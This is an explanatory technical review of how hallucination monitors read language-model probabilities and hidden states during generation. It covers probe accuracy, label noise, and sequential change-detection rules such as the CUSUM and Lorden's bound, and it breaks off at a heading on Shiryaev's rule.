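# Detecting Hallucinations Early During Generation with Sequential Tests on Internal States

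## What a hallucination monitor reads and when it must decide

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce statements that are false or have no basis in the document they are summarising. Researchers call these hallucinations. They read as fluently as the rest of the text, so a person who doesn't already know the facts is unlikely to notice them. A hallucination monitor is software that runs alongside a model and raises an alarm when the text seems to contain a hallucination. Some monitors check the finished answer, while others check it as the model writes. Checking during writing lets a system stop or change the answer before anyone relies on it, but the monitor has to judge an incomplete text.

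A model produces its response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose someone asks about the Forth Bridge and the model produces this invented response:

> The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge in Scotland. It opened in 18**96** and still carries trains today.

The bridge actually opened in 1890. If we count each word and full stop as one token and the year as two, the response has 21 tokens. The first 14 are correct, ending with "18". The 15th, "96", makes the date false.

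To choose each token, the model processes the question and everything it has written so far. It turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the output of the layer below. The vector a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state. From the top layer's hidden state at the latest token, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Once the model has written "96", that number is part of the input for everything that follows.

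### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

The date in the example is factually wrong, which anyone can check in an encyclopedia. If the user instead supplies a leaflet about the bridge and asks for a summary, the test is whether the leaflet supports the summary. A summary can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If the leaflet misprints the year as 1896, a summary that repeats it is faithful to the leaflet but factually wrong. If the leaflet gives no year, even the correct year, 1890, is unsupported.

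Studies of monitors apply different standards for what counts as a hallucination. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) looks for names, dates, citations and similar items that are factually false. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection of responses that models wrote from supplied material and in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700 responses in its test portion, 943 contain at least one such passage. A monitor can compare a RAGTruth response with its source, but a monitor looking for factually false items usually has no source and has to rely on whatever information it can get from the model's own computations.

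Some errors are also hard to locate in the text. "Gustave Eiffel designed the Forth Bridge" names a real engineer and a real bridge, and only the link between them is false. Obeso and colleagues list such relational errors as a limitation of their method because they contain no single fabricated item to flag.

### How often leading models still guess

Better models still hallucinate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a testing firm's account of its methods, describes AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions that each model answers once, in its own words and without tools. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate" for the test, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer.

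Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that at maximum effort OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra. Two Google models guessed much less often, Gemini 4 Carbon 11% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 4%.

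These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, or about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm's net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones) implies about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the test, and Carbon, which scores ten percentage points higher than Argon in accuracy, also guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer.

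The absolute numbers may not reflect ordinary use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and ordinary users ask many easy questions. Another test can give a very different figure for the same model. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in early snapshots and 2% later the same day, while Artificial Analysis reported 50% for that model.

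Outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of any of these models because the developers keep the weights private. Work on hidden states therefore relies on open models, which are mostly smaller and older. Obeso and colleagues tested five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their findings may or may not hold for the top-ranked systems.

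### What a monitor can read

The simplest signal is the probability the model gave the token it chose, usually expressed as a logarithm. If "96" had a probability of 0.3, its log-probability would be about −1.2, and at 0.95 it would be about −0.05. Perplexity uses the same probability to measure how unlikely the chosen token was. Entropy depends on the whole list of candidates and is high when the model spread its probability over many of them.

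Such signals take little compute, but they don't distinguish doubt about facts from freedom of wording. After "The Forth Bridge is a", the model could continue with "railway", "famous" or "cantilever", and none would be a mistake. The opposite failure is worse for a monitor, because a false date can have a high probability, for instance if it appeared often in the training text.

Hidden states contain more information than the final probabilities, and a probe is a small classifier meant to extract the useful part. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a token's hidden state h by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses a function σ to map the total to a value between 0 and 1. The output, p = σ(w·h + b), where w is the vector of weights, estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucination.

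The weights come from labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to mark each name, date or citation in other models' responses as supported or not. They then adjusted the weights so that p was high on the unsupported items and low elsewhere. Their probes read a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The model has to compute that hidden state anyway, so the probes add negligible computation. A high score shows that the hidden state resembles those that went with unsupported items in the training examples, not that the model knows the date is wrong.

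Itkin's monitor uses 33 numbers per token and no hidden states. The numbers include statistics of the text, the generating model's log-probabilities, and entailment signals, which estimate whether one piece of text follows from another. Itkin argues that this suits models behind commercial interfaces, where hidden states are unavailable. Because the monitor doesn't use hidden states, the delays Itkin measured don't show how quickly a hidden-state probe would detect hallucinations.

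All these scores are usually evaluated by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.87 for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, which means that a hallucinated item scored higher than a supported one in about 87 of 100 random pairings.

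The AUC does not depend on any particular alarm threshold, but it also does not measure when a probe reacts, which is a weakness for a monitor that works during generation. In a false passage of eleven tokens, roughly the average length in Itkin's data, one probe might score the first six tokens high and the last five low, while another scores the first five low and the last six high. The two can have the same AUC over all tokens, even though the second reacts five tokens later. The figure of 0.87 does not reflect timing within an item either, because Obeso and colleagues give each item the highest score of any token in it. A probe therefore gets full credit even if its score rises only at the item's last token.

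### Judging a text that is not finished

A system can check for hallucinations before the model starts its answer, while the model is writing it, or after it is complete. Before the first token, a probe can read the hidden state at the end of the question, and the system can decline to answer before anything false reaches the reader. But this allows only one decision for the whole response. If the response would have been three paragraphs of accurate history with one wrong date, the system can only withhold all of it or let the error through.

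Checks on a finished answer can be far more thorough. SAFE and FActScore break the text into claims, search for evidence and judge each claim against it. A single sentence may yield tens of claims, as Obeso and colleagues point out, and each may need several searches. Another method, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question several times and measures how far the answers differ in meaning. These methods take time and computing power, and if the text streams to a screen as the model writes it, the reader finishes reading before the check is complete.

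A monitor that works during generation falls between these. It can react to the specific token that goes wrong, but it can use only the information available up to that point. At each token it must either raise the alarm or let the text continue, and it cannot withdraw an alarm if the next sentence is fine.

In the Forth Bridge response, the onset, meaning the first hallucinated token, is token 15. If the alarm comes at token 18, "carries", the detection delay is three tokens, and a reader watching the text appear has already seen the whole date. Itkin likewise notes that when a monitor fires ten tokens late, the false claim has already appeared. An alarm at token 9, "Scotland", would be a false alarm, since everything so far is true. If the system responds to alarms by cutting the answer short, the reader unnecessarily loses correct information. If no alarm comes by token 21, the monitor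 has missed the error.

The onset also depends on the annotator. Marking the whole year as false moves it to token 14, and marking "opened in 1896" moves it to token 12. Obeso and colleagues had this problem with the phrase "born in 2002", in which only the last digits may be wrong, so they adapted their training so that a probe doesn't have to give every token of a marked phrase a high score. A difference of a token or two matters more when the delays being compared are only a few tokens long.

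Raising the alarm at any single high score can cause false alarms. Suppose a probe gives "Scotland" a spurious score of 0.62, then gives tokens 15, 16 and 17 scores of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.57, with everything else below 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 produces a false alarm at "Scotland", while a threshold of 0.65 avoids that but misses the false date. A rule that waits for three scores above 0.5 in a row ignores "Scotland" and raises the alarm at token 17, two tokens late. Waiting makes the alarm more reliable but delays it, which is the basic tradeoff in sequential testing, the branch of statistics that deals with evidence arriving piece by piece. Waiting helps only if the score stays high after the false token. If the score rises at "96" and then drops, the three-score rule misses the error too.

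How much a delay matters depends partly on the system around the monitor. If the system holds back the five most recent tokens, an alarm that comes two or three tokens late can still arrive before the user sees the flagged text, though the display is slightly slower. Systems can also respond to an alarm in different ways, from highlighting a word to stopping generation. In one experiment, Obeso and colleagues had the system stop and answer "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold.

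There are three competing views of what a monitor should be good at, and they lead to different judgments of the alarms in this example. On the first, which is Itkin's, the onset is a change in the stream of observations, and the best monitor reacts soonest after it for a given frequency of false alarms. The two tokens between "96" and "still" are therefore what matters. On the second view, someone who deploys a monitor first needs a guarantee that it will interrupt no more than, say, one correct answer in twenty, however long the answers run, and speed is secondary. On the third, an alarm is worth raising only if stopping leads to a better result than continuing. Stopping at token 15 prevents the reader from seeing a wrong date, but it also removes the true statement that trains still cross the bridge, and a second attempt might get the date wrong again.

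## How well internal states signal a false statement, token by token

Training a token-level probe requires text in which the false tokens are marked, and early studies relied on people to mark them. For *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, reply in conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change for the source to support the response, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it. Compared with a separate expert annotator, probes trained on these labels located the hallucinated spans better in summaries, equally well in restaurant descriptions and slightly worse in conversations.

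The expert's scores show how loosely defined the target is. F1 combines the share of flagged text that is hallucinated with the share of hallucinated text that gets flagged, and a perfect score is 1. On summaries, the expert scored 0.40 and the best probe 0.55. Deciding whether a response contained any hallucination was easier. On restaurant descriptions, the best probe scored 0.90 on that task and 0.56 on locating the hallucinated spans, although the two scores count different units. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also notes that hidden-state probes score lower when locating hallucinated tokens than when judging a whole response.

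### From prompts to labelled tokens

Labeling factual errors about the world takes more work than labeling departures from a source, because someone has to look up every name and date. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to do this. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new prompts, called LongFact++. Most of the new prompts ask about narrow topics in fields such as medicine, law and history. Others ask for biographies, research overviews with references, or the facts of landmark American court cases. Each question ended by asking for as many specific names, numbers, places and dates as possible, so the answers probably contain more errors than ordinary chatbot answers.

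Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the names, dates, quantities and citations in each answer. An item had to be correct in the context of its sentence, so a real person in the wrong role was an error. The researchers counted an item as hallucinated if it appeared to be wrong or if the search turned up too little to decide. A true but obscure fact can therefore be mislabelled. They discarded any item that did not match the answer word for word, because Claude occasionally annotated text that wasn't in the answer.

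In answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the median item was five tokens long, and about one in ten had 13 or more. The longer items were often whole claims about how real people or events were connected.

### Training the probe

Every token in an item takes the item's label, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported. Tokens outside the marked items all count as 0. The probe is the linear one described earlier, p = σ(w·h + b), and training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty. For a single token with label y, the penalty BCE(y, p), short for binary cross-entropy, is −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. It is near zero for a confident correct score and very large for a confident wrong one. The total penalty is

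L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s)

The sum over i covers all tokens. The weight aᵢ is 10 inside marked items and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary text would otherwise outweigh the few tokens in those items. The sum over s covers the items and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from all tokens to the highest-scoring token in each item.

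Suppose the probe scores the false year in the Forth Bridge response at 0.1 on "18" and 0.8 on "96". The token-level penalties are 2.30 and 0.22, and the larger one is for a low score on two digits that are correct. The item-level penalty is only 0.22. If the year had been right, the same scores would have given an item-level penalty of 1.61, since one high score in a true item is enough for a false alarm. Item-level training therefore suits a monitor that reacts to a single high score. It doesn't train the probe to keep its score high through the rest of the item, which a rule that requires repeated evidence would need.

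A linear probe can only use what the hidden state already contains, so Obeso and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of weights added to the layers below the probe while the original weights stay fixed. The adapters change the hidden states to make false items easier to detect, but this can also affect the model's text, which is generated from the same hidden states. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained only for detection lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a strong penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities brought the score to 71.2%, while the AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

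### What the probes achieve

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench contains medical questions that the researchers kept out of training, TriviaQA contains short trivia questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems. The recall column shows the share of hallucinated items caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported items.

| Method | LongFact AUC | LongFact recall | HealthBench AUC | TriviaQA AUC | MATH AUC |
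|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The researchers applied semantic entropy to long answers by comparing ten continuations that the model wrote from just before each item. On LongFact, this method's AUC was no higher than that of the entropy of a single token. Asking the model whether a sentence in its answer contained a hallucination also worked poorly on long answers, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68 for the two Llama models.

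For TriviaQA, the researchers kept only questions that a model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five, which removes the borderline cases. Even so, on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy beat the linear probe, 0.94 to 0.92. MATH solutions have no names or dates to mark, so the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token and labeled it by whether the final answer was right. A longer solution has more chances of a high score, so if harder problems lead to longer solutions, part of the AUC may reflect length. The result also doesn't show whether the score rose at the mistake.

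### Other models, longer answers, different tasks

A probe trained on one model's internal states also works when that model reads text another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues ran each of their five models over the others' answers, and the AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own answers. CH-Wang and colleagues had earlier run Llama-2-13B's responses through the 7B and 70B versions, trained probes on those hidden states, and found no significant difference in detection. Much of the signal is therefore available to any model that reads the text, not just the one that wrote it.

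This means an open model could monitor a closed one, although doing so requires running a second model over every token. But all the probes did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to check what a larger one writes, so a small open model may do worse at monitoring one of today's leading systems.

Answer length matters more than the choice of model. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of trivia-trained probes on short trivia. The trivia-trained probes stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, even with more trivia in their training data.

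The evidence conflicts on whether probes transfer between tasks. The HealthBench scores are as good as the LongFact ones, but CH-Wang and colleagues found that a probe trained on one of their three tasks did badly on the others. On summaries, probes trained on errors that people had planted were worse at detecting the model's own errors (F1 of 0.66) than probes trained on the model's own errors (0.75). Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that every method they analysed performed close to random outside its training data.

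HealthBench is a comparatively mild test because it changes the subject but keeps the same models, annotator and style of long answer. Training a probe on encyclopedic answers and deploying it on contract summaries, for example, would be closer to the conditions under which probes failed in the other studies.

Dubanowska and colleagues also traced much of the leading detectors' performance on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data. Once they controlled for it, those detectors did no better than supervised linear probes. Itkin also used RAGTruth, but not hidden states, so it is unclear whether the same correlation affects those results.

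### What label errors do to a false-alarm rate

Obeso and colleagues calculated their AUCs by comparing a probe with Claude's labels, some of which are wrong. A person who independently researched 50 labelled items agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also rephrased Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. The annotation process caught 729 (80.6%) but labelled 15.8% of the unchanged items as hallucinated. It never labelled a planted error "supported", and the 175 it missed were all errors it had not picked out as items to check. The researchers acknowledge that real answers are probably harder to check than Wikipedia text.

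Suppose a test set has 800 true items and 200 false ones, and the annotator wrongly marks 15.8% of the true items, about 126, as hallucinated. A probe that copied the annotator exactly would have a measured false-positive rate of zero, even though it would wrongly flag those 126 true items. A perfect probe would flag only the 200 false items, so its measured recall would be 61% (200 of the 326 items labeled hallucinated). A probe can therefore improve its measured results by learning the annotator's mistakes.

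Errors that the annotator never marked inflate the measured rate of false alarms per response, though they don't affect the AUC, which covers only marked items. Suppose there are 500 sound responses and 500 that contain one error each. If the annotator misses 19.4% of the errors, 97 flawed responses are labelled sound. A perfect monitor raises an alarm in all 97, so its measured false-alarm rate is 97 out of 597, or 16%, even if the annotator makes no other mistakes. With labels like these, no one could confirm that a monitor interrupts fewer than 5% of sound responses.

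Replacing the annotator with the more capable Claude Opus 4 raised the AUCs by only about 0.01. This is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because both annotators come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes.

### Many alarms from a good AUC

Even with perfect labels, a monitor with an AUC of 0.90 can raise so many false alarms that few people would leave it on. At the threshold where the probe with adapters from the table flags 10% of supported items, it flags 72% of hallucinated ones. In a detailed answer with 30 items, all correct, it would raise three false alarms on average. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If five of the 30 items are wrong, it would raise an average of 3.6 correct alarms and 2.5 false ones.

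Interrupting only one fully correct answer in twenty would require reducing the false-positive rate per item from 10% to about 0.17%. Obeso and colleagues give recall only at 10%, so recall at the lower rate can only be roughly extrapolated. If the scores of true and false items followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 would imply a recall of 70% at the 10% rate, close to the measured 72%, and about 13% at the 0.17% rate. The real curves may differ in the tails, and false alarms may cluster in a few answers, in which case fewer correct answers would be interrupted at a given false-positive rate.

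Ordinary words also cause false alarms. A monitor scores every token, but the AUC of 0.90 covers only tokens inside marked items. If 1% of 400 tokens outside those items crossed the threshold, there would be four more false alarms. Some researchers use measures that include these tokens. For example, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on token-level F1. But F1 is calculated from individual tokens rather than interruptions, so ten flagged tokens in a row weigh as much as ten scattered through an answer.

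### Detectors that judge the whole answer

Many newer hidden-state detectors avoid the problem of location by giving each answer a single score. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a detector that runs either before the answer begins or after the model has processed all of it. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how each layer updates the hidden state, averages the result over all tokens, and reports AUCs of 0.73 to 0.84 on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) summarises each feature of the hidden states by its highest and near-extreme values across the answer, and reaches AUCs of 0.79 to 0.92 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

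These AUCs are similar to those of Obeso and colleagues, but they measure how well a detector ranks finished answers. A system could apply such a detector to half an answer, but the detector was trained only on complete ones. Averaging across tokens also dilutes a short error. In the 21-token Forth Bridge response, the false token "96" contributes less than 5% of the average. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.86 on LLaMA-2-7B. They argue that the approach could lead to early warnings, but they did not test how early a warning would come.

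The way researchers test these detectors can also make them look more accurate than they are. Sharma and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and kept all ten in either the training data or the test data, so that the detector wasn't tested on questions it had already seen. They also compared answers only with other answers to the same question, because a detector can get a high overall AUC just by recognising hard questions. On TruthfulQA answers from Qwen2.5-7B, this stricter comparison lowered the AUC of an earlier detector called HARP from 0.78 to 0.68, and that of their own detector from 0.88 to 0.82. Token-level monitors could have the same weakness. A score that stays high throughout an answer on an obscure subject will rank many false items above true ones from easier answers, but it can't show which items within the answer are false.

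Some recent work does stay at the token level. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses token labels for SmolLM2, TinyLlama and Mistral-7B, and excludes sentence-level and document-level detectors from its comparison because one score per claim cannot be mapped onto tokens. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used two probes on Gemma-3-12B with LongFact++. One probe determines at each token whether that token continues the same item as the one before, and the other scores the item as a whole. The researchers found this split critical for reliable detection, but it means a live monitor has to wait until the item is complete to give a verdict. For long chains of reasoning, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores whole steps instead of tokens, an approach covered in a later section.

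### Why confident errors may escape

A probe may learn to detect that the model is unsure rather than that it is wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained adapters and a linear probe to predict, before the model answered, the probability it would give the correct option. On topics held out of training, these predictions correlated at 0.73 with the true values. When the untrained models stated their confidence in words, the correlation was 0.04.

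The researchers then compared the predictions with what they call output consistency, 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 if all probability is on one option and 0 if every option is equally likely. It ignores which option is correct. Suppose a question about the Forth Bridge offers four years as answers, and a model puts 97% on 1896 and 1% on each of the others, including the correct 1890. The model's accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

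On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models had learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question, and that this knowledge does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports inconsistent results for confidence probes trained in one domain, such as factual recall, and tested in another, such as logic or mathematics.

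If the same holds for token-level probes, they will tend to miss errors the model would repeat on every attempt. Such an error could leave the same internal signal as a correct statement. The results on HealthBench count somewhat against this. The probe with adapters reached an AUC of 0.91 there, while semantic entropy, which is meant to capture disagreement between attempts, reached 0.60. The probe therefore seems to use more than consistency. However, semantic entropy is a crude measure in long answers because two continuations can differ just by mentioning different true facts. Yax and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and read confidence before the answer began. A direct test would sort the false items in long answers by how often the model repeats them when it answers again, and compare the probe's recall on the repeated errors with its recall on the others.

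## The mathematics of sequential tests and quickest detection

A monitor needs a rule for turning scores into alarms. The rule in the Forth Bridge example, which waited for three high scores in a row, was arbitrary. Statisticians have studied which rule is best since the 1940s, first for testing hypotheses on data that arrive one item at a time, and then for detecting a change in a stream of data. They have proved strong results, but under assumptions that text may not satisfy.

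A simple monitor can illustrate the theory. Its probe flags 5% of faithful tokens and 40% of hallucinated ones, and it flags each token independently of the others. A single flag is weak evidence, since raising an alarm at every flag would produce a false alarm about once every 20 faithful tokens.

### Wald's test of two hypotheses

A flag is eight times as likely on a hallucinated token as on a faithful one (0.40/0.05), so its log-likelihood ratio is ln(8) = +2.08. For a token without a flag, the log-likelihood ratio is ln(0.60/0.95) = −0.46. The probabilities of independent tokens multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add, and the running sum measures the evidence from all tokens so far.

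In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) used this sum to build the sequential probability ratio test. The test decides between two hypotheses, which here are that every token of a passage is hallucinated and that every token is faithful. It has one boundary above zero and one below. It reads tokens until the sum reaches a boundary, then decides "hallucinated" if it reached the upper one and "faithful" if it reached the lower one.

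The boundaries determine the error rates. When the sum reaches the upper boundary, at height a, the tokens read so far are at least eᵃ times as probable under "hallucinated" as under "faithful". This holds for every sequence that ends at that boundary, so the total probability of these sequences under "faithful" is at most e⁻ᵃ times their total probability under "hallucinated". The total under "hallucinated" cannot exceed 1, so the test labels faithful text "hallucinated" with probability at most e⁻ᵃ. The same argument underlies e-processes, which matter for the second view of monitoring.

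Boundaries at ln 20 = 3.00 and −3.00 keep both error rates below 5%. Two flags among the first four tokens are then enough for "hallucinated", and seven unflagged tokens at the start are enough for "faithful". Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, call such limits on the error rates very imprecise. The true error rates are lower than the limits because the sum usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it.

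Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, whichever hypothesis is true, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates no higher than its own. The comparison includes tests that use a fixed number of observations. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution.

A response that starts faithful and later contains an error violates that requirement. The Forth Bridge response is faithful for 14 tokens before the false "96", so neither hypothesis describes it. Seven faithful tokens in a row go unflagged 70% of the time. In that case, the test would declare the response faithful at token 7, "bridge", and stop eight tokens before the error.

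Removing the lower boundary keeps the test running but lets the sum fall far below zero on faithful text. It falls by 0.33 per token on average, so after 300 faithful tokens it is near −100. On hallucinated text the sum rises by 0.56 per token, so the model would have to write about 180 hallucinated tokens to bring it back to zero.

### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero. If ℓₙ is the log-likelihood ratio of token n, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) is

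Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), starting from W₀ = 0,

and the rule raises the alarm as soon as Wₙ reaches a threshold b. However long the faithful text before it, a hallucination never has to make up a deficit.

Page was working on quality control in factories, where the standard tool was Walter Shewhart's control chart. This chart compares each new measurement with fixed limits and ignores all earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that Shewhart and Page both wanted schemes that were easy to use and worked well, and that the proofs of optimality came later.

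Because the sum resets to zero, Wₙ is the highest log-likelihood ratio across all tokens at which a hallucination could have begun. The token after the most recent reset is the most likely onset, so a system could start highlighting there.

Suppose the sum is at zero when a hallucinated passage begins, the threshold is ln 1000 = 6.91, and the probe flags tokens 1, 3, 4 and 6 of the passage.

| Token of the passage | Flag | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM |
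|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +2.08 | 2.08 |
| 2 | no | −0.46 | 1.62 |
| 3 | yes | +2.08 | 3.70 |
| 4 | yes | +2.08 | 5.78 |
| 5 | no | −0.46 | 5.32 |
| 6 | yes | +2.08 | 7.40 |

The alarm comes at token 6, five tokens after the onset. By chance, four of the six tokens were flagged, above the average rate of 40%. At this threshold, an alarm always requires at least four flags, and four flags within seven tokens always trigger one.

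### Measuring false alarms and delay

The time of an alarm is a stopping time if the decision to stop at token n depends only on the first n tokens. The CUSUM alarm is a stopping time, but the last token of the hallucination is not, because one has to read further to know it was the last.

Comparing rules requires measures of both false alarms and delay. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of tokens a rule processes before raising an alarm when the text stays faithful throughout. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per token.

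By Wald's argument, a sum started at any given token of faithful text has at most an e⁻ᵇ chance of ever reaching the threshold b. Every token is a possible starting point, so false alarms come at most about once in eᵇ tokens. A threshold of ln 1000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 tokens. This bound can be very conservative, and for the 5% and 40% flag an exact calculation gives about 7,000 tokens.

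Delay is harder to define because it depends on when the hallucination starts and on the monitor's earlier readings. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) defines a rule's worst-case delay as the largest average delay over all possible onsets and all possible histories before them. For the CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero, since a positive sum is already closer to the alarm threshold. The worst-case delay is therefore easy to compute, because it equals the average delay when the hallucination begins at the first token.

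Moshe Pollak later suggested a less pessimistic measure, which averages over all histories that have not yet caused an alarm and takes the worst case only over the onset. The two measures are equal for the CUSUM but can differ for other rules. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a result that explains the difference in terms of an opponent who picks the onset to maximise the delay. Lorden's measure is the delay when the opponent sees the data, and Pollak's is the delay when the opponent knows only how the rule performs on average. A language model's errors depend on what it has already written, which is some reason to prefer Lorden's measure here, although the model is not an opponent.

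### Lorden's bound

Averaging the log-likelihood ratio over hallucinated tokens gives the KL divergence D. For the flag it is

D = 0.40 × 2.08 + 0.60 × (−0.46) = 0.556 nats per token,

where a nat is the unit of evidence when one uses natural logarithms. Lorden's bound concerns every rule whose average run length to a false alarm is at least γ tokens. As γ grows, the worst-case delay of such a rule cannot be much below

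ln γ / D.

Informally, a monitor allowed only one false alarm in γ tokens must collect about ln γ nats of evidence before it raises a flag, and hallucinated text supplies D nats per token. With γ = 1000 and D = 0.556, this takes 6.91/0.556, or about 12 tokens.

Veeravalli and Banerjee outline a proof by Tze Leung Lai that no rule of any kind can manage with less evidence. Suppose a rule often raises the alarm soon after an onset, when the hallucinated tokens have supplied less than V nats. The same tokens are at least e⁻ⱽ times as probable in faithful text as in hallucinated text. Because the rule depends only on the tokens, it would raise the alarm in faithful text too. If V is well below ln γ, these false alarms are too frequent for a run length of γ. The rule therefore has to collect nearly ln γ nats, which is unlikely to happen in far fewer than ln γ / D tokens.

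Lorden proved that the CUSUM attains the bound in the limit of long run lengths. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then showed that the CUSUM is optimal at any run length, meaning that no other rule with a run length at least as long has a shorter worst-case delay.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10/0.556, or about four tokens. Improving the probe has a larger effect. If the flag fired on 60% of hallucinated tokens instead of 40%, D would be 1.14 and the predicted delay six tokens. Cutting the flags on faithful tokens from 5% to 1%, with the 40% unchanged, has almost the same effect (D = 1.18). The first improved probe has an AUC of 0.78 and the second 0.70, so a developer who chose by AUC would pick the first, although the second is marginally faster.

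When delays are short, the formula is not a true lower bound, and the CUSUM can be faster than it predicts. With the threshold at 6.91, the CUSUM raises the alarm on average at the 12th hallucinated token, as predicted, but its run length is 7,000 rather than 1,000. Lowering the threshold to 5 gives a run length of about 1,200 and an average alarm at the ninth token, while the formula predicts almost 13 for that run length.

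The bound holds only in the limit of long run lengths, so there is no contradiction. A more exact version adds a constant to ln γ / D, which hardly matters for a delay of hundreds of observations but can matter a lot for a delay of ten. Predictions of a few tokens, such as the 1.3 that Itkin computes for hallucinations at a run length of 100, are therefore best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. Moustakides's result does hold at short run lengths, so no rule with a run length as long as that of the CUSUM with threshold 5 has a shorter worst-case delay.

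### Shiryaev's rule

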